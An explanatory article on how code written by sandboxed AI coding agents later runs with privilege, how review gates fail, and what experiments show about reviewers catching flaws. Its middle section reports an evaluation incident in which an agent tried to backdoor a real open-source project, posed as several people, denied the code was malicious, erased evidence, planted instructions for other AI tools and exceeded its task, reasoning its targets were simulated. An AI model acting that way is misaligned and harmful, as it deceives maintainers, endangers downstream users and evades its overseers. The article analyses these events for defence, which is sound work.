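# How code written by an AI agent without privileges comes to run with privilege, and what review makes that safe

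## How code written without privilege comes to run with it

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a software project, edit its files and run commands, often for long stretches without human intervention. Organisations usually withhold privilege from coding agents. Privilege here means power that the agent lacks, such as reading secret keys, changing the main copy of the code or running programs on the machines that serve customers. Organisations usually withhold it by using a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around a running program. But other parties later run the agent's code with their own privileges. They rely for protection on the checks made before the code runs, which in most organisations are some mixture of automated tests, scanners and review by a colleague. Security researchers worked on the general form of this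 problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when the untrusted author was another user of a shared computer.

### One patch, from sandbox to production

A developer might ask an agent to fix a company's billing service that rounds a tax amount the wrong way. The agent works on a copy of the project. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes cloud sandboxes that give each task its own snapshot of the files, restricted network access and a quota of computing resources. Smaller designs, such as the research prototype Ark in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), follow the same idea. Ark copies the project into a temporary directory, confines its file tools to that directory, lets the model run one fixed test command and asks the user to approve the patch at the end. In the billing example, the agent changes four lines, runs the tests and stops.

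The agent, or the developer on its behalf, then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), in which machines automatically build and test the changed project. Building compiles the source code and packages it with the libraries it needs so that a computer can run it. A colleague reads the changed lines alongside the test results, approves the changes and merges them into the main branch.

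Many projects enforce this order. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists at least one approving review from another collaborator and passing CI checks as common requirements, and the merge button stays disabled until both are met. These settings are optional, and a repository may have neither. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* says that anyone with push access, the permission to change the repository directly, can complete a merge. If auto-merge is on, the platform merges the pull request automatically as soon as it meets the requirements.

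A week later the company makes a release, a numbered version of the whole program, and deploys it by installing and starting it on the production machines. The four lines now run beside the customer database with the billing service's password. The agent never had that password and could not reach those machines.

The author in this story wrote an artifact, which is anything one party writes and another later uses, such as source code, a build script, a configuration file, a package or a compiled program. The gate, here CI and the colleague together, had to approve it. The executor, here the production server, ran it with privilege. It helps to distinguish the gate from the executor because the colleague only reviewed the patch, and the server ran it without any check of its own. The crossing is the moment when someone or something runs, merges, loads or deploys an artifact with a privilege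 that its author lacked.

### Four ways across

The billing patch crossed several times. CI ran it before anyone had read it. A patch can change the tests and build scripts as well as the program, so a CI machine executes whatever the author put there, with whatever keys the machine holds. The merge was also a crossing, even though nothing ran at that moment, because colleagues copy the main branch to their own computers, later builds start from it, and much automation takes its instructions from files kept there. Deployment is the crossing people usually have in mind. If the company publishes its software, the patch can also reach strangers' machines. Attacking a target through software it trusts and installs is called a supply-chain attack.

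Configuration files are the easiest route to overlook because they look like data, yet many development tools start the programs named in them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) examined four commercial coding tools and found that in almost every case the agent only had to write a file, as the rules allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it. The researchers' employer, Pillar Security, sells a product for this problem, but the tools' makers took the findings seriously enough to fix most of the flaws.

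A sandbox restricts which files a process may open and which addresses it may contact while it runs. Those restrictions don't carry over to files the process leaves behind. When a second process executes one of those files, the operating system applies the second process's permissions. Anthropic warns in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that a sandbox with a writable project directory still lets the agent modify the project's code, and that a session able to write certain settings can leave behind commands that run unsandboxed at the next launch. A sandbox that let no files out would close this gap, but it would also make the agent's work unusable.

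Schemes that grade an agent's actions by risk can miss code that is written without privilege and later runs with it. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) separates three tiers: read-only access, editing and testing inside a sandbox, and full access, which includes credentials, deployment and package publishing. It requires human approval for full access because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. The tiers depend on what the agent itself does, so writing the billing patch belongs to the sandbox tier, even though its consequences later reached production through someone else's actions.

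### Older descriptions of the problem

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information. Hardy explained that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which it was using for which file. The compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong once the compiler had the licence.

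Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and an ordinary user has no token for the billing file. Systems without such protection are still vulnerable. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research project in which the compiler may open protected source files and the coding agent may not, although both run under one user account. That arrangement depends on the agent having no control over the build recipe or its flags, because a compiler also has output modes that can print a file in full.

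Capabilities help less when the thing handed over is itself a program. Tymshare's compiler used its authority on a file its owners never meant it to touch, whereas a production server that runs a merged patch uses its authority as its owners intend, on code they have accepted. Hardy mentions in an aside that whoever runs a program gives it authority, and that Trojan horses, programs that do hidden harm while appearing useful, rely on this.

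In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba distinguished direct threats from indirect ones. He compared them to an enemy attacking a person with a knife or poisoning their food. In a computer, an indirect threat is a harmful subroutine that one party writes and another runs. A sandbox around the author stops only direct attacks, because the subroutine does its harm when the other party runs it.

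Biba's model gives every running program and every file an integrity level, a rank of trustworthiness. The level of a program s is il(s), and the level of a file o is il(o). Under the strict integrity policy, s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), and may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s). Executing counts as reading, because a program obtains its instructions by reading them. If s reads file o₁ and then changes file o₂, the two rules together give il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁). The same inequality holds at each further step, so information never moves from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs and files it passes through.

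This is too strict for the billing patch, because the agent ranks low, so its patch ranks low, and the production server may not execute it. Biba also set out looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The server could run the patch but would then lose the right to change the customer database. The ring policy forbids only direct changes to higher-ranked files and lets programs read at any level, which leaves each program responsible for validating what it reads. Software delivery with agents resembles the ring policy. The agent cannot write to production, but production takes in what the agent wrote, so safety depends on the validation in between. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later connected the two lines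 of work by formally defining freedom from confused-deputy attacks and relating it to information-flow integrity, the kind of guarantee Biba sought.

David Clark and David Wilson proposed a standard for validation in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), drawing on the way businesses guard their accounts. They divided data into constrained items, whose validity the system maintains, and unconstrained items, such as keyboard input. Only a certified procedure may turn unconstrained data into a constrained item, and for every possible input it must either produce a valid item or reject the input. Clark and Wilson also required separation of duty, so that a person who can certify a procedure may not execute it.

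In software delivery, review takes the place of that certified procedure. A patch goes in as untrusted text and is either merged or rejected. But nobody has certified a human reader or a test suite to give the right answer for every possible patch, so review raises the trust placed in a patch with some rate of error.

### What a gate needs

Biba started from the reference monitor, an ideal gate that an earlier study of military computers had proposed. It checks every access, nobody unauthorised can tamper with it, and its designers can prove that it enforces the policy. Such proof is rarely possible for review, but the same requirements can be adapted somewhat to give four conditions for code to cross safely from running without privilege to running with it.

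*Coverage* means that every path to privileged execution passes through the review gate. It fails when CI runs an unknown contributor's patch on a machine that holds the project's keys before any reviewer has looked at the patch.

*Identity* means that what runs is exactly what the gate checked. It failed with XZ Utils, a compression library. In 2024, its release archives contained part of a backdoor, a deliberately hidden way to gain access, and that part was not in the public repository. Biba had noticed a smaller version of this problem, that a check on which named files a program uses loses its value if someone renames the files afterwards.

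Even in ordinary development, the code that runs can differ from the code that was approved if the approval covers only a single file. A ten-line deployment script may load other files that set everything important, such as who gets which permissions. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined 5,251 commits (recorded snapshots of a project) in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file that the run reads, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. A check on the approved file alone would have missed all 296 changes, which were all routine work with no attacker involved. Hossen chose repositories whose scripts depend on other files, so the share does not describe software in general, and with only 20 repositories the 95% interval runs from 36% to 71%. Approving a whole commit and running exactly that commit prevents this mismatch for files in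 the repository. For compiled programs, the corresponding tool is provenance, a signed record of which source, builder and process produced an artifact.

*Independence* means that the author doesn't control the checker and that the two don't tend to miss the same errors. Separation of duty ensures only the first. If an agent misreads a task and then writes the tests for its own patch, the tests will probably contain the same misreading, and the patch will pass.

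*Detection* means that the checker finds the faults that matter. It fails when a reviewer reads a flawed patch carefully and still approves it. Measuring detection requires both the share of bad artifacts the checker catches and how often it raises false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal because bad patches are rare. Suppose one patch in a thousand is harmful, and a scanner catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the rest. Over a thousand patches, it raises about 51 alarms, of which about one is real. A reviewer who has already dismissed dozens of false alarms is less likely to notice the real one.

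*Containment* limits the damage after a bad artifact has crossed the privilege boundary. The executor holds only the keys it needs, a release goes to a few machines before the rest, and operators can withdraw it quickly. Containment works even if nobody knows why the code is bad. *SideKernel* (2026), a design for a virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents, treats the reason an agent turns hostile as "immaterial to the threat model" and assumes that the agent controls everything inside the sandbox. Engineers can likewise assume that an agent controls everything inside a test machine or production service that runs its code.

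### Where harmful code comes from

The reason code is harmful matters for a gate. The code may be an honest mistake. It may come from an outsider, because agents read bug reports, documentation and other people's code, and sometimes follow instructions planted there. Or the agent may be pursuing a goal that its operators did not intend. *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an example from July 2026, when an agent in an AISI test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

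Biba described a program that endangers itself as "malicious or, more likely, incorrect", and that is also a reasonable first guess about a bad patch from an agent. Mistakes are not designed to evade the checks, so tests of ordinary behaviour catch many of them. The agent's description of its change is usually a fair guide to what the change was for, so a reviewer can compare the code with it.

That comparison is much less useful when an outsider has steered the agent through planted text. The outsider may know the project's tests and have chosen a change that passes them, and the agent's description may repeat the outsider's story. An automated reviewer that reads the same text can also be misled by it, so two checks that look independent can fail together. It is better for a reviewer to return to the developer's original request and ask why a fix for tax rounding changes a build script.

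An agent with a goal of its own can also react to the gate by reading the tests before it writes the code, looking for a path that gets less scrutiny, and trying again after a rejection. If a gate stops 90% of bad patches and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that learns from each rejection should do better than that. A catch rate measured on accidental bugs is therefore a poor estimate of how well the same gate would stop such an agent.

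## The AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran an agent in a cybersecurity exercise. The agent targeted an open-source project over which it had no rights. When people objected to its malicious code, it revised the code and invented a supporter. Nobody merged the code. AISI and Anthropic, which makes the model behind the agent, have since published separate investigations.

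### The exercise and its numbers

The exercise used two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times on seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The public does not get the models in this configuration. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. An agent could open a pull request over the internet connection without breaking out.

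AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs. Comparing the rates per run, about 0.40 and 0.06, is misleading because most of the 17 actions belong to one long effort by one agent, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's came from a single run. Comparing the share of runs with at least one such action is somewhat fairer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%), which leaves one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

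The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A mistake in the task instructions also made some runs much harder than others. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI's report does not establish that the two models were tested under matching conditions, and calls 17 against two "a count, not a rate". The other five models took no such actions, but they shared only 44 runs, about nine each. A model that misbehaves in one run out of five would still have a 13% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine runs.

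In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported a fairer comparison, in which eight models faced the same 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may be different on a real network. The newer Claude models had rates near zero, but they often suspected they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from better alignment or from this suspicion.

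These rates measure how often agents submit bad code to a gate. The July incident provides only one serious case for judging how often a gate stops it.

### The pull request

The agent reached the project through a series of wrong guesses. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after its permitted approaches failed, the agent noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub and looked for a repository that the machine might download software from. According to The Hacker News, one repository's name matched a keyword from the exercise's theme, which led the agent to a second developer whose email domain appeared in the test network's records. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent planned to put a backdoor into software that one of them maintained and take control of the test machine once it installed the update.

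This was an attempted crossing in the sense used above. The agent had no privilege on the test machine and tried to get its code there through a stranger's approval. It could propose a change to the project but not merge one, so it needed a maintainer, someone who decides what goes into the project.

The agent therefore tried to influence the maintainers as well as write the code. It researched them, opened the pull request and emailed them while posing as a human user. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote its branch history to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and replied with thanks from the first account. The Hacker News reports 34 hours of effort and three versions of the malicious code, each new version replacing one that people on the thread had called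 out. AISI found that the agent also considered adopting a new identity to continue.

A merge would have exposed everyone developing the project and, through its release workflow, anyone who later downloaded the installers. The maintainer's decision was therefore almost the only containment.

The agent also tried routes that did not need a merge. It sent people files and messages to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and it planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. These attempts also failed, but a maintainer who refuses every bad pull request can still be exposed if a coding assistant with access to the maintainer's computer follows instructions in a comment.

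### The people who stopped it

AISI credits a member of the public, who found the code suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for such code, and a maintainer, who refused to approve the pull request.

The accounts differ on what the member of the public examined. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's assessment, reports that an outside developer ran other code the agent had uploaded and then warned the maintainers. The Hacker News credits a human who read the changed lines in the pull request. If Anthropic's account is right, the agent was caught because it had left a second piece of malicious code in public, and it is less clear that anyone would have caught the pull request just by reading it. Anthropic had the agent's transcripts, so its version probably deserves more weight on this point.

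Even on the more favourable account, one catch is very weak evidence of how often reviewers catch such code. With one success in one attempt, a standard 95% confidence bound rules out only catch rates below 5%. The three versions of the code do not count as three trials, because people were already suspicious by the second. The false alarm rate is also unknown, because nobody has counted the honest newcomers whose patches the same maintainer would have rejected. Measuring detection requires experiments with many reviewers and known flaws.

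Independent review worked better. The agent controlled neither the maintainer nor the member of the public, and running code in isolation checks it without relying on the author's description or tests. But the agent faked independence by posing in the thread as two people, one proposing a change and the other vouching for it.

A stranger's endorsement is evidence that a patch is benign only if benign patches attract endorsements more often than malicious ones do. Suppose that one patch in a thousand is malicious, that strangers post approving comments on 5% of benign patches from newcomers, and that an agent able to create accounts posts one on every malicious patch. An endorsed patch then has about a 2% chance of being malicious, up from 0.1%, so the endorsement should make the maintainer trust the patch less.

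Formal review rules make this trick less effective. If a project requires an approving review from a collaborator, a new account with no standing in the project cannot provide one. Its comments can still wear down someone who can, much as unfamiliar accounts pressured the maintainer of XZ Utils before the backdoor there. If that person merges alone, persuading them once is enough to get the code merged.

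Because the branch was rewritten, a reviewer who had approved one version would have found different code under the same pull request an hour later. Unless the approval lapses when the branch changes, an author can get harmless code approved and then replace it.

After the incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. The clean-up had a practical purpose because later agents had already reused one agent's accounts.

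### Why the agent did it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone. When the intended methods failed, it kept looking for others, and some of the ones it found involved real people.

The task was hard, and in a number of runs AISI accidentally made it harder by giving instructions that wrongly ruled out the intended route. Anthropic judged that this made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible". But AISI notes that the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake does not explain the whole incident.

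AISI had also not told the agents to stay away from outsiders. According to the technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, they had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Its later experiments suggest that a prohibition would have helped but would not have been enough. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools and edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relies on once its transcript grows too long. When they added 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live, Mythos 5 continued attacking in all 25 replays. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Operators would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where a model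 might give it more weight, so this 12% rate is not a good estimate for ordinary use.

The last explanation concerns monitoring. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The team then quickly found the malicious pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged it immediately if they had been on. This is plausible, but Anthropic is assessing its own product.

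AISI no longer provides open internet access as standard in its cyber tests. It has also promised to monitor the tests in real time and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. These changes reduce the number of malicious pull requests that AISI's tests might send to strangers, but they do not protect a maintainer who receives one from another source.

### What the agent believed was real

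In August AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it thought the people it targeted were part of a fictional test. The agent called its targets "personas". If it believed they were simulated, the incident looks more like a damaging misunderstanding than an attack on people it knew to be real.

The October experiments make it less likely that the agent simply misunderstood. In their replays, Järviniemi and colleagues let the agent continue its task and separately asked it about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often. Five of the other six models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their behavior, though for three of them the gap mostly disappeared when they were asked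 only whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign of a planted target, although many human developers keep such a file. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they saw favoured the conclusion that let the agent continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish tasks. They did not have enough information about Mythos 5's training to test this.

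Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time when started from early points in the transcript. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. When started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively describes this tendency to continue as "momentum". Both sets of experiments used simulated tool results and relied on language models to classify the outcomes, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

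A reviewer can reject an agent's code without knowing what the agent believed. The agent's beliefs matter more when the review relies on the agent's account of itself. If asked whether its patch could hurt anyone, Mythos 5 might have answered correctly and still submitted the patch. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning justified what it was doing. The member of the public couldn't read the agent's reasoning and judged the code by running it.

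### Ordinary review, or luck

There is a good case that ordinary review worked. A capable agent with its safeguards off spent 34 hours targeting one small group of developers, who did not merge its code. The platform's permissions kept the agent from merging anything itself, and the developers needed no special defence against AI to keep its code out. AISI lists "standard good practice, human judgment, and caution around AI-generated code" among the things that prevented worse outcomes.

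But AISI also warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The person who ran the suspicious code was a volunteer, no procedure required anyone to run it, and many projects have no such reader. The agent also drew attention to itself by arguing with its critics and changing the code each time someone objected. An agent that proposed one plausible flaw and then kept quiet would have given people much less to notice.

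The permission rule was a technical barrier, and it held, but it only passes the decision to a person. In this project, code approved by mistake would have gone out with the next release. The argument that the outcome was luck therefore depends largely on whether the maintainer would have refused the code without the outside developer's warning. According to AISI's August report, the maintainer caught the code, while according to Anthropic's account, the outside developer alerted the maintainers during the agent's campaign. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and an independent review may clear this up. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers the company's own incidents and not this one.

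## Experiments on how well people find security flaws in review

Experiments published in 2013, 2021 and 2022 each gave many developers the same code containing vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, and counted how many noticed them. Many developers missed flaws that security guides have warned about for years. Their success depended heavily on whether anyone had told them to look for security problems and whether they recognised the type of flaw.

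### A single instruction

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java code that let users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the failed query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, to a log file. The program also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm with publicly known weaknesses. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

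The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, as a reviewer would after a successful CI run. The first group reviewed the code without further instructions. The second was also told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third received the same instruction and a 22-item checklist adapted from one by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. The fourth received a seven-item checklist with only the points relevant to this change. Both checklists covered both planted flaws.

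| Group | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The published table prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

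Braz and colleagues say that developers who received the instruction were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This is a ratio of odds, which are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. In the first group, eight people found at least one flaw and 25 found neither, so the odds were 8/25, or 0.32. In the other three groups together, 84 people found at least one and 33 found neither, so the odds were about 2.55, eight times as high. The probability of finding at least one flaw was only three times as high, at 72% compared with 24%.

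The effect also differed between the flaws, with an odds ratio of about 27 for the logged password and about 6 for the weak algorithm. The larger figure is very imprecise because only one of the 33 uninstructed people found the logged password. The true rate for uninstructed people could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

Even so, an instruction that takes almost no effort to give made a large difference, though 22 of the 41 people who received only the instruction still missed the logged password.

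The checklists had no statistically significant benefit. With only 117 people, the comparison could have missed a modest one, but the result for the short checklist is still surprising because it had only seven items and covered both planted flaws. Some participants said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to use it. A checklist can direct a reviewer to the line that protects the passwords, but the reviewer still has to know which algorithms are weak. One participant, for example, considered the choice of algorithm during the review and judged MD5, a weak one, to be good.

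### What reviewers usually look for

The participants' explanations suggest why the instruction helped. Nine people in the first group said they had missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something other than security, such as the code's structure or readability. Three said finding the weak algorithm was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. That assumption is risky if the security team assumes reviewers have already checked.

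*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found similar priorities among developers at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 comments from real reviews. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing code, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts. Five comments (just under 1%) concerned security.

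The share was similar in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found about 1% of Chromium's review comments were about potential security flaws.

These shares don't show how often reviewers catch security flaws, because nobody knows how many flaws passed without comment. Reviewers may say little about security because most changes contain no security flaw. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from two security-critical projects, the widely used encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. They found that reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness, but this doesn't show how often reviewers notice such weaknesses.

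Developers may also overestimate how much attention they pay to security. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners which kinds of issues they looked for in reviews, without mentioning security, and only nine named it. When later asked about security, 111 said they always considered it. The first answer fits the experiment better, though some respondents may have thought security too obvious to mention. Most respondents' organisations expected developers to ensure security, but two-thirds said their companies provided no security training.

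Reviewers also have to understand what a change is for, which the Microsoft developers described as their main difficulty. In the survey, they said finding defects required more understanding than any other aim of review. They read the author's description, tried running the code, sent emails and often spoke to the author in person. Apart from running the code, these methods rely on the author's account, and it is more reasonable to trust the account of an honest colleague than that of an agent that may have misread its task.

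### Flaws that reviewers do not recognise

Telling reviewers to look for security problems helps only if they can recognise one. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues compared two flaws, both caused by a failure to check user input. The 146 participants reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection flaw, in which the program inserts a user's text directly into a database query, so an attacker can alter what the query does. This flaw appears in textbooks and in a well-known comic strip. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative amount. The two flaws are about equally simple to fix.

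In the first review, 52 of the 80 participants whose code contained the SQL injection found it (65%), and 14 of the 66 whose code contained the unchecked number found it (21%). The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection, raising the total to 81%, but only seven more found the unchecked number, raising the total to 32%.

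The warning in this experiment was stronger than any a real reviewer receives, because it was certain to be true. Even so, about two-thirds of the people whose code contained the unchecked number missed it in a change of about 140 lines. They most often blamed a lack of attention or said they had focused on other aspects of the code, and some lacked the necessary knowledge.

The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, an unusual case that the program handled wrongly, to check that participants were taking the task seriously. About half (76 of 146) found it, with similar shares in the two groups. Eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. But the researchers found no statistical link between finding the bug and finding the vulnerability, so there is little evidence that the bug distracted people.

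Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success in either the 2021 or the 2022 experiment, so giving reviews to the most experienced developers may not solve the problem. In 2021, people who reviewed code more often did better, as did people who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. In 2022, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password. None of these factors was randomly assigned, so they may only be signs of skill or interest. The link with review time is still concerning if agents produce patches faster than a team can read them.

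The 2013 experiment was a harder test because reviewers were given a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. Researchers hired 30 developers to examine it by hand for security problems. None found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate.

The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities in that experiment also tended to report more false ones. So the security instruction may help people see more, but it may also make them readier to object to anything that looks slightly odd. The 2021 and 2022 experiments cannot separate the two effects, because every participant reviewed a flawed change. The results therefore do not show how often a reviewer with security in mind would reject good code. Since harmful patches are rare, even a small increase in false alarms could use up much of a team's time.

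The instruction may also lose its effect with repetition. Participants in the 2022 study read it once, just before a single review. A developer who sees the same sentence above every pull request for a year will probably stop noticing it. Teams might do better to show it only on changes that affect passwords, build scripts or deployment, though a person or program would then have to identify those changes correctly.

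### Adding a second reviewer

Many organisations require two approvals for sensitive code. How much the second adds depends partly on whether the reviewers miss the same flaws. In the 2022 experiment, 46% of reviewers found the logged password after an instruction, and 54% missed it. If two equally good reviewers miss flaws independently, both miss the password 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 29% of the time, so at least one finds it about 71% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, they find it only 46% of the time.

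Real pairs probably fall between these figures. If each reviewer has a chance p of finding the flaw and q = 1 − p of missing it, and their results have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is q² + ρpq. With p = 0.46 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 42%, so the pair finds the flaw about 58% of the time. A pair can do better than two independent reviewers if one knows what the other does not. In the extreme case, where each finds the flaw only when the other misses it, they would catch it 92% of the time.

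The 71% figure also holds only if both people read with full attention and one objection is enough to stop the patch. The second reviewer is less likely to read with full attention after seeing that a colleague or an automated reviewer has already approved the change. The participant who expected a separate security assessment made a similar mistake by counting on another check. Two people who trained together or who both rely on the author's explanation are also likely to miss the same things.

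A second reviewer helps least with the flaws that people find hardest to recognise. If reviewers worked independently and found flaws at the first-review rates from 2021, two of them would find the SQL injection 88% of the time but the unchecked number only 38% of the time. A 95% chance of finding the unchecked number would require 13 reviewers, compared with five for the logged password. Braz and colleagues report that the researchers who ran the 2013 experiment reached a similar conclusion, warning that manual review could be expensive and impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers.

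For such flaws, a second reviewer with different knowledge is probably more useful than one who resembles the first. A database specialist and an encryption specialist share less knowledge than two people who write the same kind of web page. A tool that checks every number against a permitted range would differ even more from the first reviewer, and fatigue would not affect its results.

### From accidental flaws to deliberate ones

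It is hard to say whether catch rates in real projects would be higher or lower. The tasks were easy in some respects, because the changes were short and the page showed everything a reviewer needed to find the flaws. In real projects, a flaw may arise from the way new lines interact with code elsewhere. Developers surveyed by Braz and Bacchelli described such flaws as hard to spot, and some added that certain vulnerabilities appear only when the code runs. In the AISI incident, too, a member of the public identified malicious code by running it.

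In other respects, the tasks were harder than ordinary work. The participants did not know the code and could not ask its author questions. At Microsoft, 82% of surveyed programmers said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they generally described as deeper and more detailed. Participants also had little at stake, whereas someone who must maintain the code or answer for a breach may read more carefully.

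The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and developers' forums, and rewarded them with a five-dollar donation to charity. In 2022, 522 people opened the experiment and 357 left before the end, so those who remained may have been unusually patient or interested. The differences between groups are more reliable than the catch rates, because random assignment should have spread such people fairly evenly across the groups. A team's own reviewers may not find 46% of logged passwords, but they will probably find more if someone asks them to look.

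All three experiments also predate today's coding agents. Agents may repeat familiar mistakes from public code, which reviewers would have a fair chance of recognising. They may also make unfamiliar mistakes in code that otherwise looks tidy, and reviewers would then catch a smaller share of them than they did of the human errors in these experiments.

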